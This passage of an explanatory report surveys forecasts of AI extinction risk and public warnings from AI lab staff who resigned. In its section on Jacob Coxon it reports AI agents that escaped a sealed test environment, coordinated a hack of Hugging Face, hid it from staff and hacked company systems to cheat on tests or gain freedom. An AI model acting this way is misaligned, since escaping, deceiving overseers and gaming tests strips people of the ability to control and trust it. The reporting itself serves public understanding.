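Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger isn't sure the discussion caused even this change, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts.

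Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that such stubbornness would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

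The format was also partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants described hastily written notes, mostly anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger recalls that one expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why one philosopher's opinion should count as evidence, and the discussion got no further.

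Forecasters who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately they predict other people's answers, tended to be less worried about extinction from AI. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts and 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters. Hadshar warns against giving this result much weight. The group of top experts had only five members, and superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

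### What would change their minds

The two sides may have covered too many topics to understand each other on any of them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller project on AI alone, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

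The sceptics and the concerned group still didn't converge. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Because the institute picked these people for their disagreement, the final medians of 0.12% and 20% show the range of the debate and don't represent the views of experts and superforecasters in general.

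The sceptics expected AI to keep advancing. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, while the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics also saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

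The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

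Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. The concerned group would become less worried if there were no such finding by 2030. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' estimates by about 1.2 points.

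Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The sceptics would worry more if AI deliberately swung a democratic election, or if a technology capable of killing everyone came to seem likely. The concerned group would respond strongly to a long war between major powers. Each side expected to change its views if its own peers did, but much less if the other side's peers did. Progress in most AI capabilities was not a strong crux, so impressive new models alone would probably not have persuaded these sceptics. They might respond more to several developments at once, which the project didn't test. Nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind.

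### The 2026 forecasts

The current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute has run since June 2025. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament, under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

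| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary compares all three groups only on a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters' slightly higher figure than the experts' is compatible with their low figures in 2022, which reflected doubts that AI would kill a large part of humanity.

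The new figures are for catastrophe, so they don't update the 3% and 0.38% estimates for extinction. In 2022 the AI experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The new figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since then, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers and each of its figures assumes a particular pace of AI progress.

The institute describes the difference between the two scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. This is not an estimate of what a law to slow AI down would achieve, because a world where the technology had hit technical limits would differ in many ways from one where a government had held back companies that could go faster. Speed itself may still matter, since panellists said that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before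 anything killed 10% of humanity.

The panel's forecasts for the two scenarios can't be used as weights to combine the two rows into a single forecast, because they are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, and the average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The two measures can differ, since a pollster who expects a party to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that it will win. In the panel's first results, from 2025, the institute reported the figures as the chance of each scenario, but it corrected its wording by early December 2025 after readers objected. The error doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts, which panellists gave as probabilities.

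The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the panel's outlook had changed by its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists answered for a second time a question about the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that panellists changed their predicted dates for AGI.

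The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. The superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. Since the dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of having it by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). In the 2022 tournament, experts had expected an "advanced AI system" by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. The definitions differ, but the superforecasters no longer expect a later date than the experts.

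### The track record so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI had advanced faster than both the superforecasters and the experts expected, and the superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

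A single surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck, although rapid progress in language models probably caused all of them.

Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse on climate technology, for example, predicting that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that happened to be right. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

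Participants' short-range accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the superforecasters' track record is a weak reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. One explanation is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-range forecasts, so the results could do little to show which group was more accurate. The underestimates of AI progress still matter for risk, because the 2026 panel considered catastrophe several times more likely if AI advances rapidly. Anyone who shares that view and learns that progress is faster than expected should raise their estimate of the risk.

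People who worry about AI did fairly well in a separate test. Epoch AI, a research group, examined forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, as Grace's survey defines it, would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They were forecasting only one year ahead, so their results don't show that they would have beaten the tournament's participants.

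### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The "1 in X" experiment that Grace and colleagues cite was part of the tournament project. Karger's team recruited several hundred members of the public for it through the online research platform Prolific. When participants answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. After they saw eight to ten known probabilities and answered in the "1 in X" format, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

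The lower figure isn't necessarily better. The researchers had changed both the format and the examples. When they removed the rarest examples in a later test, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list, and may have meant only "very unlikely".

Examples of other risks can be shown to improve a guess when the true figure is known. During the interview, Rodriguez first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million, then raised it to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. The real figure for stings is about 1 in 50,000, but there is no known figure to check estimates of extinction risk against.

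As of September 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. In the discussion under the tournament's announcement, one of its employees guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the results. Both groups did give very small percentages for nearer dates. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. The format evidently didn't stop them from giving estimates below 1%, though it may still have raised their answers for 2100.

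## Lab staff who resigned and warned

Employees who resign in public choose their own words, whereas survey respondents and forecasters answer someone else's questions. These employees tend to mix complaints about the company's conduct, such as a broken promise or an under-resourced safety team, with claims that AI could kill everyone. An employee may have witnessed the conduct, and documents or colleagues can often confirm the account. Extinction would be a future event, so even the best-placed insider has to infer the risk from what today's models do and how their makers behave.

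### Google, 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had worked part-time for ten years on neural networks, the technology behind all the leading AI models. He had long assumed that general AI was decades away, but the latest language models changed his mind. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton left so that he could speak freely about the risk, and reports that he puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton has repeated that range in interviews since.

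When he left Google, Hinton wrote on Twitter that the company had acted very responsibly, and that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected it. He probably gave up less by leaving than someone in mid-career would have, since he was 75 and said it was time to retire. Four weeks after the tweet, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

### OpenAI, 2024

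In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

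Lichtenberg calls this post nearly identical to the one Jacob Coxon wrote in 2026. The two share a theme, but Leike mostly complained about priorities and resources. He called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous but did not say how likely disaster was or when it might happen. Anyone with OpenAI's records could check his complaint about computing power, and an insider was the right person to make it. OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work, so he evidently objected more to how OpenAI was building advanced AI than to building it at all.

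Lists of safety resignations usually also include Sutskever, though he wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he later founded his own AI company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month before them, made both kinds of statement. He had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI since 2022. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. In June 2024 he told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, an estimate that covers more than extinction. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, risking the loss of shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He later started a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI may develop.

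### Early 2026: poetry, the Pentagon and better offers

Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards against misuse of its models, resigned in February 2026 to take up poetry. In his resignation letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril". The next sentence, which Gizmodo quotes, says that the peril comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. A footnote gives the term "poly-crisis" and refers to a book of spiritual philosophy. The closest he came to criticizing Anthropic was to say that staff there face pressure to set aside what matters most. Newspapers have grouped the letter with warnings about AI, but it is poor evidence about extinction from AI because it makes no particular claim about that risk.

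Alex Turner resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon, not over extinction risk. He had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes how the Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026 to supply their models for "all lawful use", which would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. Google signed a few weeks later, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. He left on 9 June.

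The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that about 600 Google employees had signed a petition against any deal involving classified work. It also reports that the contract, which Turner described as having no restrictions, says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions once the technology is in use. Because Google can't enforce that statement of intent, Turner's complaint largely holds.

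Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. He also worries about AI systems with goals of their own, and said so at a hearing in New York that autumn, but he resigned over a contract, which is still in force, and a broken pledge. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was zero could have resigned for the same reasons.

Many prominent researchers leave AI labs without publicly warning about AI. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic. In his farewell post he thanked Hassabis and called DeepMind a special place. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, had announced days earlier that he was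 going to OpenAI, and David Silver had already left to found a company that pursues superintelligence by a different method. These moves don't show that the three men think AI is safe, since Leike also joined a rival lab after he resigned and warned. But a list of only those who raised an alarm doesn't show how many others changed jobs for the usual reasons, and nobody seems to have counted them.

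### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned at the end of a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported break-outs by their models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mint, later reports by OpenAI and by independent researchers found that 700 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to hide it from OpenAI's staff. Agents also hacked some of OpenAI's systems to cheat on tests or gain more freedom. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the incidents to models using misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. Anthropic announced break-outs by its own models within about a week of OpenAI's announcement.

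Little in Coxon's earlier career suggested he would protest publicly. He is British, was 27 when he resigned, and won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a schoolboy. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, studied mathematics at Cambridge, lived among London's "rationalists" (a community that values rigorous reasoning and has long discussed AI risk) and briefly traded commodities. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI.

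Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before others train it to behave in particular ways. The job let him see closely how fast models were improving. In late 2023 he had early access to OpenAI's first reasoning model and watched it work through a tricky crossword. He also contributed to GPT-4o, which became one of OpenAI's most widely used models. His job was not in safety, and he stayed when a friend urged him to quit the work because it might endanger the world. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. He says he assumed in those years that governments would step in to slow AI development if they ever had to.

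Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek digest of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he quit, but that the change did not lift his "feeling of impending doom".

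### What the thread said

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He then predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote the sentence about what the people building AI believe after this. He added that it was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible words for the press express fear in private.

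Coxon then explained why he thought lab staff go on building. At OpenAI, he thought, they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible as themselves (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He called this an arrogant gamble that "shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack".

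Most news reports left out Coxon's optimism about coordination, but Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translated much of his thread into Croatian, included it. He thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on pace, but that preventing a global race would be harder and might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He closed by asking lab researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon never told the public what to do. That is a little unfair, given the passage on coordination, but Coxon didn't say who should impose a ban or how anyone would check that China was complying.

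Coxon had worked beside AI builders for three years, so he was best placed to report what they believe. But he named nobody and gave no number, so readers of the thread can't tell whether the colleagues he meant put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

His charge of irresponsibility is about the race between AI companies rather than a particular breach. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", which both supporters and critics use for him. He says he revealed no company secrets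 and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

### What he gave up, and what he said next

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which "vest", or become the employee's own, after a set period. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months. Coxon left after four, so he got none. He has said the cost barely figured in his decision. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. But he still has a financial stake in the industry, because he owns shares in OpenAI, which was preparing to sell stock to the public.

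In the interviews that followed, Coxon described the danger in more detail and sometimes in starker terms. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and CBS News that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would be "smart enough to kill us". Dugan reports that in October he told the New York City Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI" and that this "could end in human extinction". "More likely than not" referred only to losing control. He gave no probability for extinction, so a headline putting his odds of extinction above 50% would be wrong.

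Coxon's views on policy were milder than many people expected. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, he said that he would "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves", and that the people running them were genuine and wanted to slow down. Mint understood him to mean that Congress should work on a longer-term framework in the meantime. He thought that a "kill switch" for rogue AI, which some lawmakers wanted, would probably work on many systems for now, but would fail if a swarm of agents had already spread across the internet. He also thought the rules would need constant revision as new models appeared. His support for self-regulation is hard to reconcile with his statement days earlier that no company can build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Perhaps he saw self-regulation as the fastest available form of coordination. Politicians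 who cite his fear in support of a statutory ban on superintelligence can't assume that he proposed one.

Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, backed him publicly within a day or so. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman agreed with it hours later. Many reports attributed this to Coxon. He probably affected the timing, but Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported a slower pace two days before Coxon's thread. Development had not stopped either, and Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

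### Researchers who had already left

Within a week three more safety researchers explained why they had quit, and some newspapers described a wave of resignations following Coxon's. At least two of the three had left before he did.

Joe Benton managed a team at Anthropic working on scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. He left in late August to join the nonprofit METR. He posted his reasons on 11 September, writing that he had planned to do so at some point and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Lichtenberg mistakenly counts him among the serving Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon.

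In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents that are smarter than anyone alive and want different things, and that "humanity may not survive this transition". He also says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He doesn't single out Anthropic, his former employer, but thinks it has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck.

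Benton's demands are more concrete than Coxon's. The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026) reproduces the post in which he asks companies to disclose how close they are to recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near-misses, meet minimum safety standards, and let independent bodies confirm that they do. He notes that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents got out onto the open internet. He says a company could lose control of its systems internally without anyone outside knowing, which can worry even people who don't believe the risk of extinction is high. However, Benton's new employer does the kind of independent assessment he recommends. He and Coxon have also known each other since they were on the same British mathematics team, so their testimonies are not wholly separate.

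Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety, about three weeks before he wrote about his departure on 12 September. He too went to METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. In an NBC interview quoted by The Indian Express, he said, "There are no adults in the room." According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), Engels accepts that a safe form of self-improving AI could bring great benefits, and that the incidents so far may not be major threats in themselves. But he argues that systems that hack organisations and hide their actions are not safe enough to be put in charge of building their successors. Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, announced his resignation two days later. He wrote that he too earnestly believed AI had the potential to kill everyone, and that he would now help more people work on preventing it.

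All three were safety specialists, and Coxon had just become one. They moved to nonprofit work or left the industry, unlike Leike, who thought he could do better at another lab.

### What keeps staff from speaking

Staff at AI companies, like those at most technology firms, promise to keep confidential information secret even after they leave. They can voice their fears without breaking this promise, but they can't support them with unpublished test results or internal messages. The evidence that Coxon, Benton and Engels cite therefore consists mostly of incidents that were already public, and outsiders can't know whether the confidential evidence would be more alarming or less.

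Non-disparagement terms go further, because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included such a term, with no end date, and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested shares. Anyone who leaves a company early gives up unvested shares, as Coxon did, but it was unusual to put vested shares at risk, because they are pay that the employee has already earned.

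Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that allowed such clawbacks, some with Altman's signature. The signatures don't prove that he had read the clause, but they made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept the shares he had risked by refusing to sign, which had made up most of his family's wealth, and his refusal helped expose the practice. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

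Unvested shares discourage people from leaving even without a special clause. When Coxon quit, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so even a few months' shares could be worth a great deal. Former employees who hold vested shares also have a reason not to damage the company's reputation, though this didn't stop Coxon from attacking OpenAI.

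On 4 June 2024, soon after the dispute over the exit agreements, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that might cause human extinction. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered too little protection because they mainly cover illegal acts, and most of what worried the signatories was legal.

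The letter's signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees decide that the official channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

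In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Lawmakers asked the company about the report at the New York City hearing where Coxon testified. According to Dugan, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether sharing information was the reason for it. She said OpenAI had "strong internal policies" against retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. Her answer did not make clear whether those policies protect employees who take their concerns outside the company, which was the subject of the 2024 letter.

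## What people inside the labs say they believe

Coxon claims that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is hard to check because most of those people have never spoken publicly about extinction.

A good test would be an anonymous survey that asked a random sample of staff at several labs the same question, such as how likely AI is to kill every human before 2031. Anonymity would protect worried employees who own shares in their company and don't want to hurt it, as well as unworried ones who don't want to contradict a worried boss. Random selection would keep people with strong views from dominating, provided most of those selected replied. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Because Coxon presumably didn't mean sales staff, the survey would also have to report their answers separately from those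 of safety researchers and of the engineers who train models.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of lab staff's views on extinction risk. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. But it covers how staff raise concerns and what stops them, and the listed topics don't include extinction. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to weed out impostors partly with trivial questions that only insiders could answer. A survey about extinction would face the same difficulty, because stronger anonymity makes it harder to confirm that respondents work at the labs.

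Interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 give partial evidence of what people inside the labs believe. Eleven of the 25 participants were current or former research scientists at frontier companies, and all were promised anonymity, but the interviews were mainly about AI that automates AI research. All those still at frontier companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and were encouraged to do so. This fits Coxon's account of what people say in private, but people may discuss a danger without expecting it. One current lab researcher said the discussions go on "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI". Another expected change to be gradual, and a third thought that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

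### Hubinger, Marks and Christiano

Evan Hubinger began his reply to Coxon, quoted by Axios, with "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He didn't say who "we" were, and he gave the figure of more than 10% within a decade as his own. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he considered the risk from present models low. His worry is therefore about future systems, and the harmlessness of today's chatbots is little evidence against it.

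Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so his figure doesn't confirm Coxon's date. He could consistently think that nearly all the danger comes after 2030.

Samuel Marks wrote that the people developing AI think it could wipe out humanity, or do something about as bad, in the next few years. Fortune notes that he was speaking in a personal capacity. He gave no probability, but added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

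Marks leads a team at Anthropic and is well placed to notice such a pattern, but he gave no numbers. If he is right, one explanation is that senior staff see more of what unreleased models can do, which would be a reason to take their concern seriously. Another is that worried people founded the company and promoted others who shared their outlook, in which case the concern of senior staff would reflect who rises at Anthropic and be weak evidence about the risk. Field's interviewees described something similar in recruitment, with "deep believers" leaving academia for the labs.

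The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic company chat from after Coxon's resignation. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another said that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". They were writing to colleagues rather than to investors or lawmakers, so marketing is an unlikely motive. But only one employee is quoted as saying that everyone shared this view. The dozen employees who spoke to the reporters described colleagues meeting to raise awareness of the risks, and unworried staff would have had little reason to attend.

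Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in the week of Coxon's resignation. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary quotes him as seeing "a meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Axios reported another passage, in which he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die" if that happens.

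Christiano is confident about the middle step, that people would lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment. He doesn't say how likely people are to build one, and he says only that most people *could* die afterwards. To use invented numbers, suppose someone sees a 50% chance that such a system is built within ten years, a 90% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that everyone dies as a result. The probability of extinction by that route would be 13.5% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3). This person would firmly expect a badly built superintelligence to escape control but still think that humanity will probably survive the decade.

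Other insiders have warned only about the loss of control. In an essay, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling a genuine loss-of-control event "entirely possible if we do not act". Humanity could survive what he describes, so his essay doesn't support Coxon's claim about extinction.

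### The distance from "could" to "probably will"

Nearly all these statements use the word "could", which is as consistent with a 1% chance as with a 90% one. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is much more informative, but it is still compatible with an almost 90% chance that humanity will survive the next ten years.

*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This formal warning shows that Anthropic considered the risk worth disclosing, but it may be weak evidence of how likely the risk is. Companies list even unlikely dangers in disclosures to investors because investors can sue over one they left out.

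A few insiders consider human extinction from AI close to probable. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave no number and said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

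Palisade says that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. The interviews are good evidence that serious researchers at rival companies hold such views, but they can't show how many do.

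### What the heads of the companies have said

Company heads are often quoted as if they had all answered the same question.

| Who | When | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
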